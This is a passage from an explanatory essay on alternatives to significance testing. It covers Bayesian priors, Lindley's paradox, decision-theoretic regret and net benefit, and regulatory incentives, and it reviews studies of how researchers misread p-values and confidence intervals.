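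Rothman's answer is bias analysis, in which researchers suppose a particular flaw and calculate how it would change the estimate. In the antidepressant study, the flaw could be an inherited trait that the adjustments missed, present in 60% of the families where the mother took the drugs and 20% of the others. If the trait doubled a child's risk of autism, it would inflate the ratio by a factor of (0.6 × 2 + 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 2 + 0.8), or 1.33. Dividing by that factor lowers the ratio from 1.61 to 1.21, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.94. If the trait tripled the risk, the corrected ratio would be 1.02, leaving almost no increase in risk for the drugs to explain. Geneticists and psychiatrists would have to judge whether such a trait exists, and a p-value of 0.0505 does not help them do so.

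## The case for deciding by probabilities and consequences

A doctor who has read the invented trial's interval, from −0.3 to 10.3 points, still has to choose a treatment. Suppose again that a benefit of at least 3 points would justify switching. The interval does not give the probability that the true benefit is that large or show how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Bayesian statisticians try to calculate that probability, and decision theorists try to weigh the harm.

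Many critics of significance tests separate decisions from other uses of statistics. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, distinguishes decision-making from summarising research and from choosing what to publish. A researcher summarising a trial can stop at the estimate and its interval, but a doctor with a patient also has to decide on treatment.

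### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible true difference before the trial's data arrive. The analyst multiplies each probability by how likely the trial's result would be if that difference were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The rescaled products form the posterior, which gives the probability of any hypothesis about the treatment.

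The simplest choice is a flat prior, under which all differences are equally probable before the trial. The posterior for the invented trial is then a normal curve centred on 5 points with a standard deviation of 2.68, and the probability that the new treatment is better is about 97%. The claim "more than 0" also had a severity of 0.97, but the 97% here is the probability that the treatment works. That reading depends on accepting the flat prior, and few doctors would agree that, before the trial, a treatment is as likely to cut the death rate from 20% to 5% as from 20% to 19%.

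A sceptic might use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. It gives a 13% chance, before the trial, that the benefit exceeds 3 points. It carries about as much information as an earlier trial of the same size that found no difference. If τ is the prior's standard deviation, s the standard error and d the observed difference, the posterior is centred on

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,d = \frac{2.7^2}{2.7^2+2.68^2}\times 5 \approx 2.5 \text{ points},$$

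with a standard deviation of 1.9. The sceptic's best estimate is therefore half the observed difference. The table adds a hopeful prior, which is equally narrow but centred on a benefit of 5 points.

| Prior | Best estimate after the trial (points) | Probability of any benefit | Probability of more than 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5.0 | 97% | 77% |
| Sceptical | 2.5 | 91% | 40% |
| Hopeful | 5.0 | over 99% | 85% |

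All three analysts think the treatment is probably better than the old one. Whether they think it is better by enough to justify switching depends heavily on the prior, and a company could choose the hopeful prior as easily as a convenient significance level. Recording the prior before the trial and publishing the results under several others would help protect against this. A larger trial also narrows the disagreement. With 4,000 patients per arm and the same death rates, all three priors give a probability between 97% and 99% that the benefit exceeds 3 points.

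Another way to settle the argument is to take the prior from earlier trials. Erik van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues did this with 23,551 trials from the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews. In Gelman's blog post *Understanding p-values* and the discussion beneath it, they report that 29% of the trials were significant at 0.05 and that only 12% had a power of 80% or more. They estimate that the observed effect points in the right direction in 95% of trials with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. A flat prior would give 97.5% to 99.5% for the same trials, which somewhat overstates the certainty about direction. They also estimate that an exact repeat of such a trial would be significant only 37% of the time.

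These figures describe a typical trial in the database. A new drug may have stronger or weaker laboratory evidence than most, and someone still has to decide which earlier trials resemble it. Researchers outside medicine often have no such database. The choice of prior is now a practical matter as well as a philosophical one, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on Bayesian trials in 2026, and auditors can use priors to stabilize their estimates for small groups.

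### How strongly a p-value can count against the null hypothesis

None of the three priors assigns any probability to a difference of exactly zero. To test the null hypothesis, Bayesians assign it a positive probability, often 50%, and spread the rest over other values. They then calculate a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under the null hypothesis divided by their average probability under the alternative. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

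The average under the alternative depends on which effects one thinks are likely, so different analysts get different Bayes factors. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, avoid choosing by looking for the alternative that makes the null hypothesis look worst. Under the null hypothesis, all p-values are equally likely, so their density (the relative frequency of values near a given point) is 1 everywhere. If there is a real effect, small p-values are more common. Sellke and colleagues describe this with the density

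$$f(p) = \xi p^{\,\xi-1}, \qquad 0 < \xi \le 1,$$

where a smaller ξ (xi) piles up more of the p-values near zero. For an observed p below 1/e, or about 0.37, the density is greatest when ξ = −1/ln p. Dividing the null hypothesis's density of 1 by this maximum gives the smallest possible Bayes factor:

$$B_{\min} = -e\,p \ln p.$$

For the invented trial, whose p-value is 0.062 before rounding, the minimum is 0.47, so the data are at most about twice as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. If the odds were even before the trial, the null hypothesis would still have a probability of at least 0.47 ÷ 1.47, or about 32%, after it. If only one in ten such treatments worked, that probability would be at least 81%.

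| p-value | Minimum Bayes factor | Lowest probability of the null hypothesis, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 11% |
| 0.005 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 2% |

Sellke and colleagues also checked this by simulating a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs had a negligible effect. Among the trials with a p-value very close to 0.05, at least 23%, and typically nearly half, were of drugs with a negligible effect. The 23% minimum is lower than the table's 29% because it allows for the extreme case in which every working drug has the effect most likely to produce a p-value near 0.05.

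The probability of the null hypothesis can therefore fall below the bound of 32%. A researcher who had predicted a benefit of exactly 5 points before the trial, and considered no other alternative, would put it at 15%. But few people can predict an effect so precisely, and most realistic alternatives leave the null hypothesis with a probability above 32%. Sellke and colleagues warn that their formula is biased against the null hypothesis, and recommend a full Bayesian analysis when the alternative is clear.

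The trial makes the new treatment 91% likely to be better under the sceptic's smooth prior, but leaves at least a 32% chance of no difference under the even-odds prior. Sellke and colleagues use "exactly zero" as shorthand for any difference smaller than about a quarter of the standard error, here 0.7 points in either direction. The sceptic's prior gave that range a probability of 20% before the trial and 12% after it, whereas the even-odds prior gave it at least 50% before the trial. The dispute is therefore about how often new treatments do almost nothing. Someone who thinks half of them do should be much less impressed by a p-value of 0.06 than someone who thinks nearly all treatments have some effect, good or bad.

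### Lindley's paradox

A p-value depends on how many standard errors separate the estimate from zero, whatever the size of the sample. A Bayes factor also depends on the sample size, so in a large enough study the p-value can be significant while the Bayes factor favors the null hypothesis. Dennis Lindley made this conflict famous in 1957, although the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had described it in the 1930s.

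Three of the invented trials show how it arises. Suppose the null hypothesis has a prior probability of 50% and that, if it is false, the true difference is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Patients per arm | Observed difference (points) | p-value | Bayes factor (above 1 favours the null hypothesis) | Probability of the null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
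| 400 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 35% |
| 45,000 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 200,000 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 70% |

The largest trial is statistically significant, yet its data make the null hypothesis more probable than it was before. A difference of 0.3 points is more than two standard errors from zero, so it would be unlikely under the null hypothesis. It is even less likely under the alternative, which spread its probability over differences of many points, most of which the trial was precise enough to rule out. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* mentions a test for extrasensory perception with a p-value of only 0.003, even though the data were 12 times as probable under the null hypothesis as under the alternative.

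*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the conflict to the averaging over possible effects rather than to the initial 50%. The averaging works the same way whatever probability the null hypothesis starts with. In *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Alexander Ly go further and argue that the conflict does not require giving a single point its own probability.

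Statisticians draw different lessons from the paradox. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) argues that the mistake is using the same significance level at every sample size, and that neither school is at fault. The z value at which the evidence starts to count against the null hypothesis should rise slowly as data accumulate. With the prior in the table, it is about 1.4 for 400 patients per arm and 2.7 for 200,000. Neyman and Pearson's theory allows this because the investigator chooses the level, but the custom of always using 0.05 does not.

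Critics of Bayes factors object that the result depends too much on the spread of the prior, which nobody knows. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, proves that for any result significant at 0.05 in a simple normal model, one choice of spread favours the null hypothesis and another favours the alternative. In the trial with 200,000 patients per arm, reducing the prior's standard deviation from 5 points to 0.3 changes the odds from 2.3 to 1 for the null hypothesis to about 4 to 1 against it. The reversal happens at about 2.1 points, so an analyst who thinks real treatments usually change death rates by 2 points and one who thinks they change them by 3 would reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

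This is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know whether an effect exists at all, such as physicists looking for a new particle. It hardly affects the doctor, who needs a benefit of 3 points. The estimate is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.13, so the chance of a 3-point benefit is almost zero under any reasonable prior. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that replacing the single point with an interval can avoid the paradox, and an interval is also what a decision usually requires.

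### Comparing expected losses

Even when people agree on the probability that a treatment will help, the right decision depends on the consequences. A 40% chance of a worthwhile benefit may be enough for a dying patient but too little for someone with a cold. Decision theorists therefore ask how much harm each possible mistake would do and how often a given rule would lead to it. The economist Charles Manski, the main advocate of this approach in medicine, argues in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (2019) that it should replace hypothesis testing.

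The invented trial could guide the choice of treatment under either of two rules. The first is to adopt the new treatment only if it is significantly better at the 0.05 level. The second, which Manski calls the empirical success rule, is to adopt whichever treatment had fewer deaths. If the true benefit is 5 percentage points, rejecting the new treatment leads to 50 more deaths per 1,000 future patients. A trial of this size misses significance about 54% of the time, so the expected loss from the significance rule is about 27 deaths per 1,000. The new treatment would do worse in the trial only 3% of the time, so the expected loss from the empirical success rule is about 1.6 deaths per 1,000.

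| True benefit of the new treatment (points) | Expected deaths per 1,000 from adopting only on significance | Expected deaths per 1,000 from adopting the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | under 0.1 |
| 5 | 27 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 18 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| −1 (new treatment worse) | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| −2 (new treatment worse) | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The significance rule saves only a few lives per 1,000 if the new treatment is harmful, and it can lose many more than that if the treatment works.

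Nobody knows which row of the table is true. A Bayesian would average over the rows, weighting each by its prior probability. Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov prefer not to rely on a prior, and judge each rule by the row where its regret is largest. Regret is the expected loss compared with always choosing the better treatment, and the rule with the smallest maximum regret is called the minimax-regret rule. In the invented trial, the maximum regret from picking the arm with the better results is about 4.6 deaths per 1,000, which occurs when the true difference is 2 percentage points in either direction. For the significance rule, it is about 27.5 deaths per 1,000, when the true benefit is 4.4 percentage points.

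Regret measures the loss against the best available choice. This matters because someone who considered only the worst harm a treatment could do would never adopt one, since even the best trial leaves some chance that the treatment is harmful.

Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, apply the method to a trial from early in the pandemic. Researchers in China gave 99 patients with severe Covid-19 two antiviral drugs, lopinavir and ritonavir, on top of standard care, and gave another 100 standard care alone. After 28 days, 19% of the patients given the drugs had died, compared with 25% of those given standard care alone. The interval for the difference ran from 17.3 percentage points in the drugs' favour to 5.7 against them. The investigators reported observing no benefit, and American treatment guidelines then cited the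 lack of statistical significance.

For a trial of that size, Manski and Tetenov calculate a maximum regret of 71 deaths per 1,000 for the significance rule and 12 per 1,000 for the empirical success rule, which picks the arm with the better observed results. The significance rule would need about 4,000 patients per arm to bring its maximum regret down to 12. A doctor who followed the empirical success rule would have prescribed the drugs.

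That prescription would have been a mistake, though one that led to few extra deaths. RECOVERY, a much larger British trial, later found that lopinavir and ritonavir did not reduce deaths. One disappointing drug does not refute a rule that should do well over many decisions, and if deaths are the only outcome counted, nothing is lost by choosing either of two treatments with the same death rate. But patients would still have had the side effects and somebody would have had to pay for the drugs, so a good comparison has to include those consequences too.

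In *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019), Manski and Tetenov account for side effects when choosing the size of a melanoma trial. Surgeons can remove the lymph nodes near a tumour or monitor them by ultrasound. Removal may prevent deaths, but it can cause lasting swelling. A trial assigned about 970 patients to each option, which gave it 83% power to detect a 5-point difference in survival. Its designers therefore accepted a 17% chance of losing 5 points, which is an expected loss of 0.85 points. If swelling reduces the value of a patient's life by a fifth, Manski and Tetenov find that 244 patients per option would keep the expected loss from choosing the option with better results within that limit. The number would change if the harm of swelling were valued differently.

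### Net benefit for prediction models

Doctors also use software that predicts a patient's risk of diseases such as cancer, and they need to know whether acting on its predictions does more good than harm. A significance test can show that a new blood marker is related to cancer without showing that testing for it improves care. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit, which puts useful and needless interventions on one scale.

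The doctor first chooses a threshold risk at which a biopsy is only just worth doing. Suppose it is 10%. Among ten patients at exactly that risk, one has cancer and nine do not, so the doctor is treating one cancer found as worth nine needless biopsies. For n patients and a threshold risk t,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

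In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer. A model puts 300 of the patients above the 10% threshold, and 80 of those 300 have cancer. The net benefit is 0.080 − 0.220 ÷ 9, or about 0.056, which is as good as finding 56 cancers with no needless biopsies. If the doctor biopsied everyone, the 900 needless biopsies would exactly offset the 100 cancers found, for a net benefit of zero. If adding a blood marker to the model spared 10 healthy patients a biopsy and changed nothing else, the net benefit would rise by only 0.001, even though the marker's p-value could be tiny in a large study.

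Patients and doctors who worry more about cancer than about biopsies will choose a lower threshold. Researchers therefore usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. If one model has a higher net benefit than the other models across the whole range, it is the best choice for everyone whose threshold falls in that range. The calculation assumes that observed results will hold for future patients. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, Manski (2022) studies the similar practice of acting on estimated risks as if they were correct, and judges it by maximum regret.

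### Disputed losses and lasting decisions

The table of expected deaths gives equal weight to a death caused by the new treatment and a death it could have prevented. Many people would give more weight to the first, in line with the old medical principle "first, do no harm", but the usual threshold requires an extreme version of that principle. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, reports that a one-sided 5% test minimises maximum regret only for someone who weights harm from adopting a worse treatment 102 times as heavily as equal harm from rejecting a better one. The two-sided test used for the invented trial has only 2.5% on the side that leads to adoption, so the same calculation gives a weight of about 280. Someone who weighted harm from adopting a worse treatment three times as heavily would use a one-sided level of 34%.

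Rice and Krakauer got a ratio of 40 for the same two-sided test because they penalised all wrong claims equally. Here small mistakes carry little penalty, and a strict threshold mainly prevents small mistakes.

People can also disagree about which losses to count. Suppose the new treatment's side effects and cost are as bad as 3 extra deaths per 100 patients. A doctor who weights gains and losses equally should then adopt it if the expected benefit is above 3 points. A doctor with a flat prior expects a benefit of 5 points and adopts the treatment, while one with the sceptical prior expects 2.5 points and does not. The two still disagree, but the calculation shows that they differ about the prior and that they could agree if one of them valued the side effects differently. A verdict of "not significant" would have shown neither the difference in priors nor the importance of how the side effects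 are valued.

A stronger objection is that adoption is hard to reverse. Once a treatment has become standard, patients may be unwilling to risk being assigned to the old one, so the trial that would expose a mistake may never take place. The expected losses above assume a single choice between two treatments and leave out the option to wait for more data. Suppose 1,000 patients a year need treatment. If doctors adopt a treatment that is 1 point worse and keep it for ten years, 100 people die needlessly. If they wait two years for a second trial of a treatment that is 5 points better, 100 people also die needlessly. The difficulty of reversing a decision therefore justifies asking for more evidence in some cases, but it has to be weighed against the deaths caused by delay, and neither consideration is a reason to set the threshold at 0.05.

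Manski and Tetenov accept that it can be reasonable to put the burden of proof on a new treatment when standard care is known to work well. They thought this argument was weak for Covid-19 in 2020, because standard care was a few months old and had never been through proper trials.

### Deterring weak products

A company decides whether to run a trial, knowing what standard of evidence the regulator will apply. The discussion so far has ignored that decision and taken the trial in front of the doctor as given. Accounting for the company's choice leads to decision theory's best argument for strict thresholds.

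Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a company that knows its drug is useless. A trial costs $10 million and gives the drug a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million and does not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and runs the trial. If 20 useless drugs were tested for every good one, and trials of the good ones had 80% power, 56% of approved drugs would be useless. If the regulator lowered the chance of approving a useless drug to 0.5%, the company would expect to lose $5 million even when approval is worth $1 billion, and would not run the trial.

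Tetenov's rule follows because a useless product is unprofitable to test if its chance of approval is less than the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. This explains two features of significance tests that are otherwise hard to defend. Testers limit false alarms first and consider misses afterwards, and they limit the probability of a false alarm without regard to how bad the product is. Both make sense if the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited and the aim is to deter people from submitting them. Manski calculates expected losses for a given set of treatments, so his approach leaves out this deterrent effect.

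The threshold this argument supports depends on what a trial costs and what approval is worth, and it can be far from 0.05. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts it at about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial. Bates and colleagues are more worried, because a company with a useless drug would choose a cheap trial and a lucrative market. They assume a cost of $50 million and consider a simplified rule requiring two significant trials, which a useless drug would pass about once in 1,600 attempts. The company would expect to lose $44 million if approval were worth $10 billion, and to gain $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. If one significant trial out of two were enough, the company would expect to gain $444 million even with approval worth $10 billion.

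This calculation conflicts with one that considers only patients. Bates and colleagues cite a Bayesian decision analysis by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, who weighed the harm of useless drugs against the harm of missing good ones and recommended thresholds from 1% to 30%, depending on the disease. Bates and colleagues object that the looser thresholds would attract trials of unpromising drugs. They also admit that their model leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which deter companies from such trials whatever the threshold.

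Companies seldom know that a drug is useless, which makes deterrence harder. In the $100 million example, a company would break even on the trial if it gave the drug a 7% chance of working. If all applicants were in that position, 47% of approved drugs would be useless, even though no company would test a drug it knew was useless. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, conclude that the threshold usually must be stricter than Tetenov's ratio in such cases. It can be looser when companies dislike risk, because they then apply only with drugs they have some confidence in. A regulator who overlooked companies' aversion to risk could set the threshold so strictly that nobody would apply.

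Bates and colleagues would replace the single threshold with a licence whose value grows with the evidence. They measure evidence by an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. If a company's permitted profit is at most the trial's cost multiplied by the e-value, it cannot expect to gain from a useless drug. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the scheme to trials that the company may stop at any time. For a useless drug, the chance that the running e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. After a $50 million trial, a regulator could therefore allow $500 million of profit at the first level and a further $2.5 billion at the second. A company with a useless drug would expect at most $25 million from each level,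 which together would only cover the cost of the trial. No regulator is likely to cap profits this way soon, and the FDA currently has no power over prices.

The incentive argument applies only where somebody profits from approval. Manski and Tetenov argue for picking the better arm only when the treatments are carefully chosen, the trial has no financial conflict of interest, and all the outcomes that matter to patients are reported. A hospital that compares two old, cheap drugs has no applicants to deter, and a strict threshold mostly keeps in use whichever drug the hospital happened to use first.

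## Do people reason better from intervals than from p-values?

The case for reporting intervals depends partly on the claim that readers draw more sensible conclusions from them than from p-values. For example, a doctor who sees "−0.3 to 10.3 points" should judge a result better than one who sees "p = 0.06". A few researchers have tested this by showing people the same results in both forms, but many more have tested how well people understand one form or the other.

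The fullest survey of this work is *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, which Per Lytsy and colleagues published in November 2026. It covers 55 studies from 1963 to 2024, with more than 15,000 participants, from undergraduates to professional statisticians. In most studies, participants judged whether statements about a result were true or false. The questions and participants differed so much between studies that Lytsy and colleagues did not combine the answers into a single figure.

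### Errors about p-values

In 1986 Michael Oakes described an experiment to 70 academic psychologists. It had two groups of 20 people, and the difference between them had a p-value of 0.01. Oakes asked which of six statements were true:

- You have absolutely disproved the null hypothesis.
- You have found the probability that the null hypothesis is true.
- You have absolutely proved your experimental hypothesis.
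- You can deduce the probability that the experimental hypothesis is true.
- You know the probability that rejecting the null hypothesis would be a mistake.
- If you repeated the experiment many times, 99% of the results would be significant.

All six are false, but for three of them, between 60% and 86% of the psychologists answered "true". The last statement is far from true, because even if the true effect were exactly as large as the observed one, only about three-quarters of the repeats would be significant at the 0.05 level.

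Other researchers later reused or adapted these questions. In a German study, 80% of research methods teachers got at least one of the six wrong, as did 90% of research psychologists and all of the students. In a Swedish study with two similar questions, only one in eight statisticians and epidemiologists answered both correctly.

Counting everyone who makes at least one mistake is a harsh way to score a test. Someone with an 80% chance of judging each statement correctly would still have a 74% chance of getting at least one of six wrong. Error rates for individual statements are more informative, and in Oakes's study they were still high.

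People can fail a quiz about definitions and still draw sensible conclusions from data, so experiments on conclusions are more relevant. Blakeley McShane and David Gal gave summaries of studies to several hundred authors from leading journals, varying only the p-value. The respondents' conclusions depended on whether the p-value was below 0.05, even when the question was only about the people in the study. In the invented trial, such a question would be whether fewer patients died under the new treatment than under the old one. The answer is yes whatever the p-value, because 60 patients died under the new treatment and 80 under the old one.

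Lytsy and colleagues partly defend McShane and Gal's respondents. The summaries described randomised comparisons of drugs, so some respondents may have thought they were being asked whether the drug had caused the difference, which a p-value does bear on. This could explain why the answers changed with the p-value, but not why they changed at 0.05. Most respondents also said they had no particular statistical model in mind. Older evidence for the cliff effect, a sudden drop in confidence at the threshold, is mixed. A 1986 study of 85 psychologists found the effect, while a 2001 study of 18 suggested that others had overstated it.

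### Errors about intervals

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, adapted Oakes's method for intervals. They gave 120 researchers and 442 students a fictional 95% confidence interval for a mean, from 0.1 to 0.4, and asked them to judge six statements, including one that the true mean had a 95% probability of being in that range. Again all six were false by the strict definition, and only about 2% of the participants rejected them all. Experience made almost no difference, and Rink Hoekstra wrote in a blog post, *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals*, that researchers knew almost as little as students who had not yet taken a course on the subject.

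The 2% figure is less informative than it seems. If all 562 people had tossed a coin for each answer, about 9 of them, or 1.6%, would have rejected all six statements. One of the six was that we can be 95% confident that the interval contains the true mean. That is close to how many teachers explain the idea, and statisticians still argue about whether it is acceptable. Because every statement was false, anyone inclined to agree with a plausible sentence also got a low score.

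García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The interpretation of scholars' interpretations of confidence intervals*, argue that the questionnaire's design may have produced its result. They repeated the study in Spain with two extra statements that they considered correct. One was that the claim about the true mean is "true with probability 0.95", which critics regard as the mistake under study. Between about 50% and 80% of their first-year students accepted each of the original false statements.

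Several other questionnaires have similar faults. In a Greek survey of medical residents, the answer marked as best was that the true risk ratio had a 95% likelihood of being inside the interval. In a Saudi survey, all three answers offered for the meaning of a p-value were wrong. Errors like these make it hard to know how common misunderstanding is, but many questions would have to be faulty to account for all the misunderstanding reported in the literature. Low response rates probably make misunderstanding look less common than it is, since people who like statistics are more likely to answer a survey about it.

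People also misread intervals. Geoff Cumming and colleagues found that many researchers expect about 95% of repeat studies to give an estimate inside the original 95% interval. The true figure is about 83%. Both the original estimate and the new one vary by chance, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of either one. The original interval therefore extends only 1.96 ÷ √2, or 1.39, standard errors of the difference on each side, and about 83% of a normal curve lies within that range.

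Readers who check whether two intervals overlap are using a much stricter test than they realise. When two equally wide 95% intervals just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006.

### Comparing the two formats

None of this shows which format works better, because people who misunderstand both might still do less harm with one. Fiona Fidler, Hoekstra and a Chinese group led by Lyu each collected data on both formats.

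| What people did | Who | With p-values or tests | With intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a non-significant result as "no effect" (Fidler) | Australian students | 39% | 13% |
| Mentioned the size of the effect (Hoekstra, 2012) | 30 researchers | 42% | 57% |
| Made at least one error about the meaning (Lyu, 2018) | 362 Chinese students and researchers | 99% | about 90% |
| Made at least one error about the meaning (Lyu, 2020) | 1,479 Chinese scientists | 89% | 91–94% |

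Fidler's result is the best evidence for intervals, which cut the mistaken reading of "no effect" by two-thirds. But the participants were students, and 13% of them still made the mistake with intervals. Hoekstra's 15-point gap is weak evidence because the sample was too small. Lyu's two studies had opposite results and used different questions for intervals and p-values, so they do not favour either format.

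Coulson and colleagues asked 330 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to compare two studies with similar results, only one of which was statistically significant. Among respondents who were shown intervals, 94.7% of those who interpreted them without mentioning significance said correctly that the studies broadly agreed, compared with 40.0% of those who mentioned it. A second experiment with 50 academic psychologists found a similar pattern.

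This is a huge difference, but Coulson did not assign anybody to think about significance or to ignore it. People with better training may be more likely both to ignore significance and to notice that the studies agree. Or people who already thought the studies conflicted may have mentioned significance to explain why. The researchers did control the format, and answers were generally poor in both formats. As the title of Coulson's paper says, confidence intervals "permit, but don't guarantee, better inference".

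The most awkward result for supporters of intervals comes from Hoekstra's 2012 experiment with 66 PhD students, whose confidence changed suddenly at the 0.05 threshold more often with intervals than with p-values. Hoekstra and his co-authors had expected the opposite. This may have happened because an interval makes it easy to see whether zero is inside it, while a p-value of 0.06 still looks close to 0.05. The students did make fewer errors when they saw intervals, and were less confident that the effect was real and that a repeat would succeed. That caution was probably an improvement, since people tend to overrate how often significant results replicate.

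Lytsy and colleagues conclude that intervals may reduce some errors but do not eliminate them, and may introduce others. That seems right, and the evidence for even a modest benefit is limited. Fidler's, Coulson's and Hoekstra's experiments together had only about 1,000 participants, many of them students.

### What authors do with their own intervals

Published papers offer another test, because their authors have a real result to explain and plenty of time to think about it. *A review of high impact journals found that misinterpretation … was common* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) examined 50 trials from four leading medical journals. The trials were published after the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, and none had a significant result for its main outcome. The abstract gave a confidence interval in 48 of the 50.

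The intervals had almost no influence on the conclusions. The authors based their conclusion on the values inside the interval in only one of the 50 abstracts. In 28 abstracts (56%) they concluded that the treatments did not differ, and in 19 (38%) they stressed that the difference was not significant. In two they recommended one treatment anyway, and in one they acknowledged uncertainty.

Some of the 28 may have been right. The largest trial had more than 12,000 patients, and a trial that size can sometimes rule out any worthwhile difference. But the authors hardly ever gave this as their reason.

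Hemming and colleagues cite a stroke trial as an example of better practice. The odds ratio for a poor outcome was 1.25, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.60 and a p-value of 0.08. The investigators wrote that the interval extended from a trivial benefit to a serious hazard, that chance might explain the result, and that doctors needed more evidence. They also wrote that the drug "worsened outcomes", which is rather strong for that interval. Still, a reader learns much more from their account than from "not significant".

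Researchers in other fields use intervals in much the same way. *The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance*, a study of a veterinary journal from 1997 to 2017, found that authors left most of their intervals uninterpreted. In 61% of the discussion sections that contained intervals, the authors read at least some of them as significance tests. Hoekstra, in *The interpretation of effect size in published articles*, checked 33 psychology articles from 2013. All reported an effect size, but in 25 the authors never commented on whether it was large or small. Hoekstra suspects that researchers avoid such comments because others might call them subjective, whereas nobody can dispute whether a p-value is below 0.05.

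*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, by Stephen Murphy and colleagues, covers more papers and several years. Its estimate that 81% of articles treated a non-significant finding as no effect is probably too high. The researchers classed "X did not predict Y" as a mistake but "we did not find an effect" as acceptable, and when an article contained both kinds of sentence, they usually scored the mistaken one. Two coders agreed only 79% of the time on whether a given sentence was a mistake, and 70% of the time when each picked the sentence independently. Counting only articles that claimed there was no effect in people generally gives 58%. Only about 5% of articles discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

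The share of articles with the mistake was 82% in 2009, 85% in 2015 and 78% in 2021. Comparing 2021 with 2009, the odds ratio was 0.78, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.28. The odds of making the mistake may therefore have halved or risen by a quarter, so reporting "no change" would be wrong. The interval does rule out a fall as large as reformers hoped for.

Some evidence suggests that journals can change what authors write. In *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of major HIV and AIDS journals*, Stang, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 31,000 abstracts. Among abstracts with any statistical inference, the share with a confidence interval rose from 11% in 1988 to 56% in 2022. In the last six years of the study, 56% of such abstracts still contained words like "significant", though the software could not tell whether they were used in the statistical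 sense. In *The Lancet HIV*, only 31% contained such words, and 89% had an interval. The journal may attract different authors, and using a word less often does not prove better reasoning.

### Giving up p-values

In February 2015 Trafimow and Marks, editors of the psychology journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, told authors in *Editorial* to remove p-values, test statistics and any statement about "significant" differences before publication. The editors thought p < 0.05 was too easy a test to pass, and they expected the ban to improve the quality of submissions. They also banned confidence intervals, because a 95% interval does not have a 95% probability of containing the true value. The ban is therefore a test of reporting effect sizes with no measure of uncertainty, not of replacing p-values with intervals.

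Fricker and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, read the 31 papers that the journal published in 2016. Seven of them reported a total of 64 standardised differences between groups. Fricker and colleagues calculated approximate p-values from the sample sizes and found that 32 of the 64 differences were not significant at 0.05, including 20 of the 29 that psychologists would conventionally call "small".

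Readers cannot easily tell how precise an estimate is from the estimate alone. With 50 people in each group, an estimated difference of 0.35 standard deviations has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.74. With 500 in each group, the interval is 0.23 to 0.47. A paper that reports only "0.35, a small effect" does not show which of these intervals applies.

One paper described two experiments on whether reading about protests changes people's belief that society is just. Of its 20 regression coefficients, 13 were not significant, but the authors wrote about at least five of those 13 as if they were real effects. Their main finding was that the effect of reading about a protest depended on how strongly people identified with the protesters. The estimate for this interaction was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.26, yet the paper's title states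 the finding as a fact.

Some of Fricker and colleagues' other examples are weaker. They criticise one paper for drawing a general conclusion from a result with a p-value of 0.064, but the reformers' complaint is that 0.064 and 0.05 are nearly the same. The bigger problem is that they did not examine the journal's papers from before the ban, so their study shows that overclaiming continued but not whether it became more common.

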